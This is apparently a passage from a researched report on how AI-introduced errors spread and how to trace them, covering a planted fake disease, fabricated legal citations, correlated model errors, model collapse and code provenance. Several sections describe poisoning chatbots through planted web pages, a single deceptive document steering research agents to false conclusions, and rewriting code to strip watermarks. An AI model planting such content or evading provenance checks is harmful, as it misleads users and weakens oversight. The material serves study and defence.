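Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the paper made language models more likely to present the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This would be a loop much like Wikipedia's, with a chatbot in place of the encyclopedia. Her explanation is plausible, but chatbots were already repeating the disease seven months before the paper came out, so their later answers don't show that the paper made a difference. Asking the same chatbots the same questions just before and just after publication would have been a better test.

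The errors took far longer to correct than to spread. The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease, and says that the editorial staff no longer trusted the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. *Nature* reported on the experiment on 7 April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for almost two years. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), still lists the made-up authors. After the publicity, several AI systems began giving correct answers.

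The bixonimania experiment tested how an AI-introduced error could spread. It can't show how often AI systems invent diseases, because people planted this falsehood on purpose. A few web pages were enough to get the false claim into chatbots' answers, and a reference to it could pass a journal's review. The published examples don't show how often chatbots repeated the claim, because they don't include how many questions the team asked or how many answers left bixonimania out. The disease was also new, so no correct pages competed with the false ones. A false claim about a well-known disease would probably have spread less easily.

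### AI-written papers in Google Scholar

Some published papers are written at least partly by a chatbot, and Google Scholar lists them beside ordinary research. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched for two phrases typical of ChatGPT at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers containing at least one of them. After reading the papers, they judged that 139 involved undisclosed and potentially deceptive use of a chatbot.

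Of the 139 papers, 89 were in journals that the main scholarly databases don't cover, 19 were in journals they do, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. More than half dealt with health, the environment or computing. Google Scholar had no useful way to filter results by publication status or peer review, so a reader could not easily separate these papers from the rest.

Haider and colleagues also searched for copies of the papers and found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental papers at 56, or about two addresses per paper. ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, was the most common location. If a journal retracts one of these papers, the copies elsewhere may stay online without a warning. Multiple copies don't show that other researchers believed a paper, because its own authors may have uploaded many of them. The study did not examine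 whether later papers repeated any false claims.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It could detect only papers whose authors had carelessly left a chatbot's stock phrase in the text, and those phrases have probably become rarer now that many chatbots can search the web. It also didn't measure how many statements in the papers were false. Later researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, have instead counted fabricated references, which can be detected without such phrases. Their counts show that the problem has grown well beyond the 139 papers, although a paper with a fabricated reference may otherwise be sound.

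### False cases in a court ruling

Judges justify their rulings by citing earlier ones, and the decisions of higher courts bind the courts below them. A false case cited in a lawyer's filing has no authority, and the opposing lawyer or the judge can still catch it. If the judge relies on it, it becomes part of the reasoning behind a ruling that people must obey.

After a Georgia trial court granted Nimat Shahid and Sufyan Esaam a divorce, Shahid asked it to reopen the case. She argued that Esaam had not properly notified her of the proceedings because he had used service by publication, in which a public notice replaces delivery of the papers. The trial court refused. On 30 June 2025, the appeal court found that the refusal relied on two cases that did not exist, which Shahid's side had pointed out in its appeal (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*).

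The false cases seem to have come from the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that judges in many state courts have a lawyer draft the order, and that this order was apparently written that way. According to the *Shahid v. Esaam* entry in a catalogue of AI errors in legal cases, the court apparently took the cases from the husband's brief. On either account, the judge accepted one side's citations without looking them up.

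The appeal judges checked the citations in Lynch's briefs. Eleven of the fifteen were fabricated, according to the same catalogue, and the judges fined her $2,500, the most their rules allowed. FMG Law notes that they suspected a generative AI tool had produced the false cases. AI probably introduced the error, but this has not been confirmed.

| | False citations in a filing | False citations in a ruling |
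|---|---|---|
| Example in this case | 11 of the 15 citations in the husband's briefs | Two cases in the trial court's order |
| Immediate effect | The appeal judges fined the lawyer | The court refused to reopen the divorce |
| What it took to undo it | The judges disregarded the false cases | An appeal, and then a new hearing |

A count of false citations in filings therefore can't be used as a count of corrupted rulings. The opposing side, which has a strong reason to look for mistakes, provides most of the protection in a court. That protection is weaker when the winning lawyer drafts the order, because the other side may not examine the final text until the judge has signed it. If Shahid had not appealed, the order would probably have stood.

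Courts have an advantage over journals once somebody finds the mistake. The appeal court vacated the order, cancelling its legal effect, and sent the case back for a new hearing on Shahid's request. Lawyers also routinely use databases that show whether a higher court has overturned a decision. Readers of a scientific paper get no such warning about a retracted source unless they look for one.

The order was also unlikely to spread its errors further. A trial court's order doesn't bind other courts, so few judges would have had reason to cite it, and the first higher court to consider the two false cases rejected them. A false case in an appeals court's opinion would be more dangerous, since lower courts would have to follow the ruling. Even if the same false case appeared in two rulings, it could be a common-cause error, in which two lawyers got it separately from the same model.

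## The same error repeated by shared models and retraining

The number of times an error appears isn't enough to establish how it got there, whether it is a false court case in two rulings or a faulty line in a thousand programs. Suppose that the invented upload check, which lets visitors into `/uploads-private`, appears in 1,000 projects. If one developer published it and the other 999 copied it from that developer or from each other, 999 cases came from another case, so the spread number R is 0.999. If all 1,000 developers each got the check from the same language model, R is zero. Growth in the count over time isn't enough to distinguish the two either, because more people may take up a popular model each month, just as more people may copy a popular file.

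### Telling copies from common-cause errors

A project that had the faulty check before the supposed source did can't have copied it from there. A later date shows only that copying was possible. If a model was producing the same line throughout that period, many projects would have later dates even without copying.

Fork history is better evidence because GitHub records which repository a fork came from. This helped Eriksen establish that most files containing the invented package name `react-codeshift` were copies. Pasted code seldom leaves such a record.

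Where no record exists, incidental details such as an odd variable name or a misspelled comment can help. Suppose a comment above the faulty check contains the word "direcotry", and people who paste the function keep the misspelling 90% of the time. If a model asked for the function makes the same misspelling once in 1,000 attempts, the misspelling is 900 times as likely to appear in a second project if the function was copied as if the model generated it independently (0.9/0.001). If the model makes the misspelling in 30% of its attempts, the ratio is only 3. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate the model's rate by giving it the same task many times, as long as the model version that people used is still available.

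By this test, a shared package name is usually weaker evidence of copying than a shared fabricated reference. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. Fabricated references seem to recur less. Xu and colleagues asked each of 13 models many times for references on the same subjects and scored how consistently the answers repeated. Depending on the model, the average score was as high as 0.58 for real references, but no higher than 0.23 for invented ones. The most often repeated titles were those of famous papers, which appear many times in training data.

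*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of fabricated references fell after filtering for those that several models gave, or that one model repeated for the same prompt. This filter would not work if models usually invented the same references.

The difference makes sense, because a package name is a word or two, while a reference also needs authors, a journal, a year and page numbers. If two answers agreed on each of six details 70% of the time, independently, they would agree on all six only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). However, Xu and colleagues' score compares repeated answers from one model, so it doesn't show how often different models invent the same reference. Some fabrications may also be much more predictable than average, as "Education Governance and Datafication" perhaps was.

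### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues examined a second collection of answers, from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. After allowing for other factors, two models built on the same architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two from the same company about 7 points more often. In the first collection, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who buys from two companies may therefore be getting two very similar models.

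The comparison with chance assumes that all wrong answers are equally plausible. If one wrong answer is far more plausible than the rest, even models with nothing in common will often choose it. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that excess agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline, or different models and questions. This is a serious objection to claims about why models agree, but it matters less to someone who uses one model to check another, because an error that both miss goes undetected, whatever caused it.

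Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation must come from the events themselves, since an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors

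If two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in the same code, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% when they miss exactly the same ones. For cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two reviewers who each miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

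Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 models tested on true and false statements. They took each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its written answer. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At those correlations, 4.2% and 3.3% of errors in the example would get past both reviewers, so choosing a different family helps a little. Replacing one reviewer with another who misses only 5% of errors would help more, lowering the figure to 2.9% even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

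The benefit of mixing families was just as small in the actual tests. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With a second method of reading the internal activity, mixing families made the result slightly worse, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is better than relying on the companies' names. Using a more accurate reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

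Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is more than 72, they share an error, because the claims contradict each other. But if both models accept only the false claim, checking for contradictions can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If each pair has the same correlation, n reviewers are worth about

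n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.679 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.679, or about 1.5. Models from different developers do somewhat better, but Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

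### Model collapse

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a mistake that one model adds to the web can end up in the next model's training text. This could make models worse in general or preserve a particular false statement, and the two problems have different remedies.

The general decline is called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained language models on text that earlier models had generated. The output became less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original text. Druck and Smith explain in *RAG Collapse* (2026) that this happens partly because no finite sample represents its source perfectly and no model fits its training data perfectly.

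They illustrate the sampling problem with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose probabilities match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die made from its results. The chance of losing the 2 in the first ten rolls is 16% ((5/6)¹⁰), and the chance of losing at least one of the six numbers is 73%. Language models lose rare words and facts in much the same way.

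The main reply, made by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues in *Is model collapse inevitable?* (2024), is that developers can keep the original data and add synthetic data to it. In the die example, suppose the original record has 60 rolls, ten of each number. If ten new rolls without a 2 replace that record, the chance of a 2 falls to zero. If they are added to it, the chance falls only from 16.7% to 14.3% (10/70), and it stays above zero as long as the original rolls are kept.

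By 2026, researchers disagreed mostly about mixtures of real and generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, and reports that accumulating real data reduces it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that fully replacing real data with generated data causes collapse in a simplified statistical model, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving.

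These results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting worse each generation. A little real data may prevent an endless decline, but further improvement is still harder when even a small share of the training data is generated. A developer who can keep text from before language models were common is also unlikely to replace all of it with generated text.

The danger is probably greater for small languages. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that generated text can more easily overwhelm a small body of real text, and that collecting more real text is expensive. The Greenlandic Wikipedia fits this description, because machine-generated text there outpaced the few people who could check it.

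Keeping real data does little against a single false statement, because the real data may contain it. For example, Gracia found officially corrected errors in a collection of EU law used for training, and all of them came from the original publications. Model collapse might even remove some errors, since it tends to eliminate rare content.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented example of one error surviving in language models is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that sounds technical. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell et al., 2025) traces it to two unrelated mistakes. Software used to digitize two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in two Iranian papers, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real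 technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in another paper and reported it online in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, suggested that a language model had learned it from the faulty scan and that fraudulent authors had then copied it from each other. By April 2025, the phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

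Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by having them continue passages from the 1950s papers. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that the researchers could identify this source only because OpenAI had named it as training data for GPT-3.

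This is strong evidence that a scanning error got into several generations of models, but it doesn't prove that the models put the phrase into the papers. The 2017 and 2019 papers are older than GPT-3. Most of the papers Magazinov found had Iranian authors, so some could contain the same translation mistake made again, which would be a common-cause error with no language model involved. Others may have copied earlier papers. The test also used passages from the articles in which the phrase arose. A model that completes those passages with the phrase might never use it when asked to describe a laboratory method.

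GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could both have learned the phrase from the old scan that GPT-3 learned it from, so its survival doesn't require models to learn from each other's output. It is plausible but unproven that a model's output spreads the phrase to new papers and that later models learn it from those papers.

Removing the error from training data is hard. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. Such an error could do more damage in code. Shing-hon Lau, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that a model could repeat an unnoticed vulnerability in everything it helped to write.

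### The faster loop through web search

An error can also return without retraining if someone publishes a chatbot's false answer, a search engine lists the page, and another chatbot reads the page and repeats the claim. This can take days or weeks. For example, chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, within weeks of the first blog post about it.

Chatbots already cite many AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four AI search services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Druck and Smith used a different detector, which classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's sources as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, which marketers have a strong reason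 to write about. Neither study measured how many of the pages were false.

Answers based on web search don't necessarily become less accurate when many of the pages searched are AI-written. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten ordinary web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added AI-written pages until these made up 67% of the collection. The AI-written pages then filled about 80% of the top ten search results, but answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. These pages had been compiled from the ordinary ones and were correct more often, 67% of the time compared with 52%.

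When Yu and colleagues instead added pages in which a model had replaced facts with plausible falsehoods, a simple keyword search put some of them in the top results. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited these pages, which made up only 0.5% of its citations even at the highest level.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. When they gave the agents a single document supporting a false conclusion, the share of reports that adopted that conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Whether the document was near the top or the bottom of the search results made little difference.

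The two experiments differ mainly in how convincing the false pages were. Yu and colleagues' pages began as clickbait and competed with ordinary pages on the same question. Zhu and colleagues' documents usually looked like research papers from respected institutions, and some described methods or results that didn't exist, so there might be no correct page on the same subject. Five models, including the three that ran most of the agents, had each recognized every document as misleading when asked to check it. Like the coding agents that could identify a copied flaw afterwards, these agents often didn't use what they could have learned by checking.

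The 54.7% is a rough estimate of s, the share of reuses in which an error passes unnoticed. It applies to a convincing false page, before any human review. If people published two such reports for every false page, R would be 2 × 0.547, or about 1.1, just enough for the error to keep spreading. But the researchers planted documents designed to deceive, and nobody has measured how many reports people publish from each false page.

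Druck and Smith tested what happens when a model's own answers become its sources. In one version of their experiment, a model answered a question ten times using real web pages. The researchers then had a model expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the pages with it, and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds. For questions asking for a list of names, such as the most popular video streamers, all ten answers contained the same names in 3% of cases at the start, 23% after a single replacement and 88% at the end. In a more realistic version, where the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, the final figure was still 77%. Across all versions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with essentially one answer. The models also cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict. Druck and Smith describe a related 2025 simulation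 by a team led by Wang, in which different models sharing one collection of documents became more alike.

These experiments show a loss of variety rather than the spread of errors, because Druck and Smith excluded factual questions with a single correct answer, but they suggest what could happen to an occasional mistake. One streamer appeared in half of the answers at first and in all of them later, while others disappeared, and different streamers survived in different runs. If chance alone decided, a false statement in one answer out of ten would eventually vanish about 90% of the time and spread to every answer the other 10%. The simulations added no new human writing, which might have slowed or stopped the process.

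Errors that reach a chatbot through search should be easier to correct than errors learned in training. A chatbot can give the right answer as soon as it stops finding the false page, whereas a model that learned the error may keep repeating it until its developer trains a new one. But the false page may have copies elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues found that further false documents added little to the effect of the first, so removing nine copies out of ten might change very little.

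## Tracing an error to its source and to its copies

Someone who finds a mistake may need to trace where it came from and where it has spread. For the invented upload check, the source is the commit that added the faulty line, and perhaps the coding agent that wrote it. The error also reached the clinic's booking program, the code of the programmer who pasted the function, and the security handbook. Git blame can find the commit in seconds, but no command finds everyone who pasted the function. Both searches rely on provenance records, which show where a piece of code or text came from and how it was made, and which are most complete for linked packages.

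### Finding the programs that load a flawed package

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, normally with the name and version of each. Vulnerability databases list the packages and versions with known flaws. Suppose the maintainer of `uploads` publishes a warning about version 3.2.0, and the clinic wants to know which of its four programs have the flaw. Its developers would:

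1. take the affected version from the warning;
2. search each program's SBOM for an npm package called `uploads`;
3. compare the version listed there with the affected one;
4. check whether each matching program can reach the faulty path check.

The first three steps could give these results:

| Program | What it really contains | What its SBOM lists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking program | `uploads` 3.2.0 | `uploads` 3.2.0 | Correctly reported |
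| Staff directory | `uploads` 3.2.1 | `uploads` ^3.1.0 | Possible false alarm |
| Patient forms | `uploads` 3.2.0, through `forms` | `forms` only | Missed |
| Newsletter tool | A pasted copy of the faulty function | Nothing relevant | Missed |

The staff directory's problem is common. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, found that missing or inexact versions make scanners either report too many vulnerabilities or ignore affected components. Microsoft's tool gave more complete version information but found fewer components.

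The choice of tool can matter more than anything the developers do. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared 55,444 SBOMs that six tools had generated for 3,287 code repositories. Agreement between tools on which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. Two lists that differ this much can't both be complete and correct, though the comparison doesn't show which tool is right. Results also differed between versions of the same tool, so the clinic might get a different list after a routine upgrade.

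Tests of these tools have often ignored pasted code. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), one common test counts only the components that package managers list. A tool tested this way could get a perfect score and still miss the faulty function in the newsletter tool.

An error in a vulnerability database affects every search that uses the incorrect record. For example, a mistaken CVE record roughly doubled Google's first count of packages affected by Log4Shell.

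### From a package back to its source code

The package file that npm distributes is separate from the code on GitHub, and someone could have changed the code before packaging it. A signed build record links the package to its source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security standard, specifies what this record should contain, including the source repository and commit, the service that built the package, and a hash of the finished file. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash.

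SLSA has three levels for builds. The lowest requires only that the record exist. The next requires a hosted build service to sign the record, so that outsiders can detect later changes. The highest also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps, which makes the record much harder to forge.

With a record for `uploads` 3.2.0, an investigator could trace the installed file to the exact commit and use git blame to find the faulty line. The signature isn't evidence that the line is correct, because a flaw that the maintainer approved also gets a valid signature. The record can also list the build's dependencies, but SLSA doesn't guarantee that this list is complete or require information on which lines came from an AI tool or another project.

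### Searching for copied code

Since pasted code has no list of users, clone search compares the code itself. Suppose the faulty check is `path.startsWith("/uploads")`. Adding a slash, as in `path.startsWith("/uploads/")`, stops it from accepting `/uploads-private`. A search for the faulty version can be strict or loose:

- **Exact hashes** match identical files. They are fast enough for billions of files and produce almost no false matches, but one extra space hides a copy. They also miss pasted functions.
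- **Normalised text** ignores comments and spacing and can compare one function at a time. It would find the programmer's pasted copy unless she had renamed a variable.
- **Normalised names** replace every variable name with the same placeholder, so renaming no longer matters. But if the program also replaces text in quotation marks, the faulty check and the corrected one become identical.
- **Partial matching** accepts functions that share most of their words or structure. It finds edited copies, along with more unrelated code.
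- **Matching by behaviour** looks for code that does the same job, however it is written. It can find a completely rewritten copy, but many of its matches will be independent work, some of it safe.

Looser searches find more copies but also match sound code, so the matches need a further test. Akhoundali and colleagues, for example, tested suspected file servers by trying an attack on them.

A match between two programs is weaker evidence of copying when AI wrote the code. *Same Same But Different* (2025), a study of plagiarism detection, found that AI-generated programs resembled one another in structure more than human-written ones did. A clone search may therefore return common-cause errors along with real copies. This hardly matters to someone repairing the flaw, who has to correct both, but counting both would inflate an estimate of the spread number.

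Two archives make it possible to search nearly all public code. World of Code, which He and colleagues used to study copied files, and the nonprofit Software Heritage both identify each distinct file by its hash and link it to the commits and projects that contain it. One lookup can therefore find thousands of copies and the oldest known one, even if its owner has since deleted it. The oldest known copy isn't necessarily the original, because the archives lack private code and programmers can put any date on a commit. Software Heritage also records when it collected the code, so the file must have existed by that date, which the programmer can't alter. A hash only matches identical files, so finding a function pasted into a different file requires a much slower search of the files' contents.

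### Labels for AI-written code

None of these methods shows whether an AI system wrote the faulty line. The simplest evidence is a label in the commit message, which developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried to make standard in 2026. Contributors who had used AI were to add an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first named the tool and the model version. The rule arrived with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). In July, Brauner (2026), a kernel developer, shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that tool and model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information.

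At a meeting in Prague on 8 October, the kernel's maintainers decided to drop the tag, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). By November, the rule was gone from the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which still holds the person submitting AI-generated code fully responsible for it. A separate guideline, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, still asks contributors to say which tools they used and which parts of the work those tools affected.

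That information may now be harder to find. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that the developers preferred to put it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. Mailing-list archives keep cover letters, but the commit doesn't include them, so someone using git blame would have to look for the email separately.

The tag failed mainly because too few people used it. About 10% of the 18,533 commits examined for Linux 7.3 had one, although developers believed AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. During the discussion of Brauner's change, the documentation maintainer, Jonathan Corbet, said at least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting patches. Vlastimil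 Babka, another developer, argued in an exchange with Stoakes (2026) that nobody could enforce the rule because contributors could deny using AI.

A missing tag was therefore weak evidence that AI had not been involved. Suppose AI helped with 40% of the commits and every tag was accurate. Of every 100 commits, 10 would have a tag, and 30 of the other 90 would still involve AI. A missing tag would lower the probability of AI involvement only from 40% to 33%.

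Other projects have similar gaps. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of the AI policies of popular open-source projects require disclosure. The Python library `requests` tells contributors to remove tags that name an AI tool as co-author. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked for disclosures in pull requests from 2026. The median share of pull requests with a disclosure was 0.43% for 11 quantum computing projects and 4.56% for eight other scientific projects. In one project where half of the commits had a disclosure, one maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145.

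Even an honest label may be vague about what the AI did. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), a study of 14,300 commits, found that most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing code. Searches for AI use also give different results depending on where people look. Khosravani and Mockus found that a search of pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed the use of Claude Code, while a search of commits missed almost all projects using OpenAI's Codex.

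A commit label doesn't identify which lines the AI wrote, and it is lost when somebody pastes the code elsewhere. Some coding tools record each line that a model adds. Git AI, for example, stores this information in git notes, which are attached to commits but kept separately from the code. An ordinary clone of a repository doesn't include these notes, and pasted code loses them too. No published study seems to have measured how accurate these line-level records are or how often they survive later edits.

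### Watermarks and style detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the code itself, so a pasted function can keep it. When several words would work equally well, such as `folder` or `directory` for a variable, a secret key determines which ones the model should favour. Anyone with the key can count the favoured choices. If each choice in unmarked code has an even chance of being favoured, the probability of finding at least 60 favoured choices out of 80 in a long file is about 4 in a million. The upload check might contain only five such choices. All five would be favoured by chance in one of every 32 unmarked functions (0.5⁵), so a search of millions would produce too many false matches.

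Editing weakens the pattern. *SynMark* (2026) points out that developers who reuse code often rename variables, reformat it and reorganize it. Its watermark survives these changes better and stores an eight-bit message. The 256 possible values could be enough to identify a model version, but not a particular user or conversation.

A watermark is less likely to survive when another model rewrites the code. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), the watermark survived in 32.8% of files that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, largely because that older model kept some of the original names. Stronger models chose new names and structures throughout. The study concludes that this limits every method that adds a watermark to the wording and structure of finished code.

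*SWaRL* (2026) reports better results for a watermark that the model adds while generating code. After two different models rewrote the code, its detector's AUC was still 0.819 and 0.884 on one set of tasks. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen watermarked program a higher score than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the rewriting models were small, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current coding agents. In November 2026, *RoCoMark* still described resistance to rewriting as a pressing problem. Watermarks also work only if the model's developer adds them and someone with the key is willing to check for them.

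Style detectors don't rely on the tool or its user to disclose that AI was used. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested them on 7.8 million commits after hiding the AI signatures. The best reached an AUC of 0.859, but agents' commits differed from people's mainly in the length of their messages, and a commit message isn't copied when someone pastes a function elsewhere. When the test included agents that were absent from the training data, the AUC of a detector based on vocabulary fell to 0.524, where 0.5 is chance.

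Detectors that examine only the code have improved since *AI Code in the Wild*, whose detector mistook about 29% of human files for AI. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained one copy of a language model on AI-written code and another on human code, then compared how well each copy predicted every word or symbol. Their detector wrongly flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. In the main test, it found an average of 48.4% of the files containing AI code when set to allow 1% false alarms.

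That average combines two very different results. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the detector scored 90.7 on files written entirely by models it had not seen in training. It scored only 50.4 when a model had filled gaps in human code, where labelling every file as human would have scored 39.8. The second score is lower partly because a model continuing somebody's file imitates its names and layout. Agents normally work this way in existing projects, so the detector performs worst where it is most needed for tracing errors.

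The value of a positive result depends on how common AI code is. In a collection of 10,000 files where AI helped to write 200, the detector would correctly flag about 97 (0.484 × 200) and wrongly flag 98 others (0.01 × 9,800), so about half of the files it flagged would be false positives. If AI had helped to write 3,000 of the files, about 95% of the flags would be right, but the detector would still miss more than half of the AI files.

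### When it helps to know that AI wrote the error

Once someone has found a faulty line, knowing that AI wrote it makes little difference to the repair. Whether a person or an AI made the mistake, developers can use the version number to find the programs that load the package and clone search to find the copies, and they make the same correction.

Knowing the author is more useful for finding similar errors, because the agent that wrote the upload check may have made the same error in unrelated projects. To measure how often it does, researchers would need to know which model version to test, and preferably which instructions and existing files the agent had read, since agents can copy flaws from nearby code. The model's name was the most useful part of the tag for this later search, although Brauner was probably right that it adds little to the review of a single patch.

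A search by tag misses AI-assisted commits that were never tagged. About 10% of the 18,533 Linux commits, or 1,850, had a tag. If AI had helped with 40% of all the commits, or about 7,400, a review of every tagged commit would cover only a quarter of the AI-assisted work. Searching for the faulty pattern is often better, because it also finds the same mistake in code written by people. Knowing which commits AI helped write is most useful when there is no pattern to search for, such as when an agent has left out a permission check.

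LPAR objects that without the tags, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI caused a serious defect in Linux. Removing them also makes it harder to compare AI's error rate with people's, although people added the tags so selectively that they would have been poor evidence for that comparison. Other kernel developers wanted the tags for reviewing patches. The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in a July exchange with Layton (2026) that he wanted a signal of AI use during review, but by October he supported removing the tags.

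### Tracing references and claims

Scholarly papers have their own provenance records. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for a publication, and agencies such as Crossref store the title and other details registered under it. A reader can use the DOI in a reference to find the cited work, and a citation index such as OpenAlex to find later papers that cite the same work.

These links connect papers rather than claims. If one figure in a paper turns out to be wrong, the index lists every work that cites the paper, including those that used a different part of it, so somebody has to read each one. A work that repeats the figure without citing its source isn't listed. Fabricated references are even harder to trace because OpenAlex usually has no record of the supposed work, though Google Scholar's citation-only entries can accidentally provide one.

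Automated reference checkers try to find false references before or after publication. They look up each identifier, search databases for the title and flag anything they can't match. A failed match can mean that the work doesn't exist, that the databases don't cover it, or that the software misread the reference.

### How a reported 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, a preprint by H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. Survey papers summarize a field, and later authors often reuse their reference lists, so fabrications in them could spread unusually far. After a reader questioned the numbers, İlter audited the same papers again. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) found fabrications in only 0.14% of the references.

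The first audit extracted the references from PDF files and often lost the spaces between words. When a web address directly followed a valid DOI, the software combined the two into one identifier that did not resolve. The audit classified 154 citations as broken links, but 116 of them had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. It also treated fragments of tables and captions as references.

For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files. The new software looked up DOIs and preprint numbers, searched Crossref and OpenAlex, and kept references it couldn't find separate from those it couldn't check. İlter then judged 326 doubtful references with help from Claude. Thirteen of the 9,012 references that could be checked were fabricated.

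None of the 13 fabrications was among the 939 citations that the first audit flagged. The second audit automatically confirmed 652 of the 939 as real works, and another 208 did not correspond to any reference in the papers. The first audit also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

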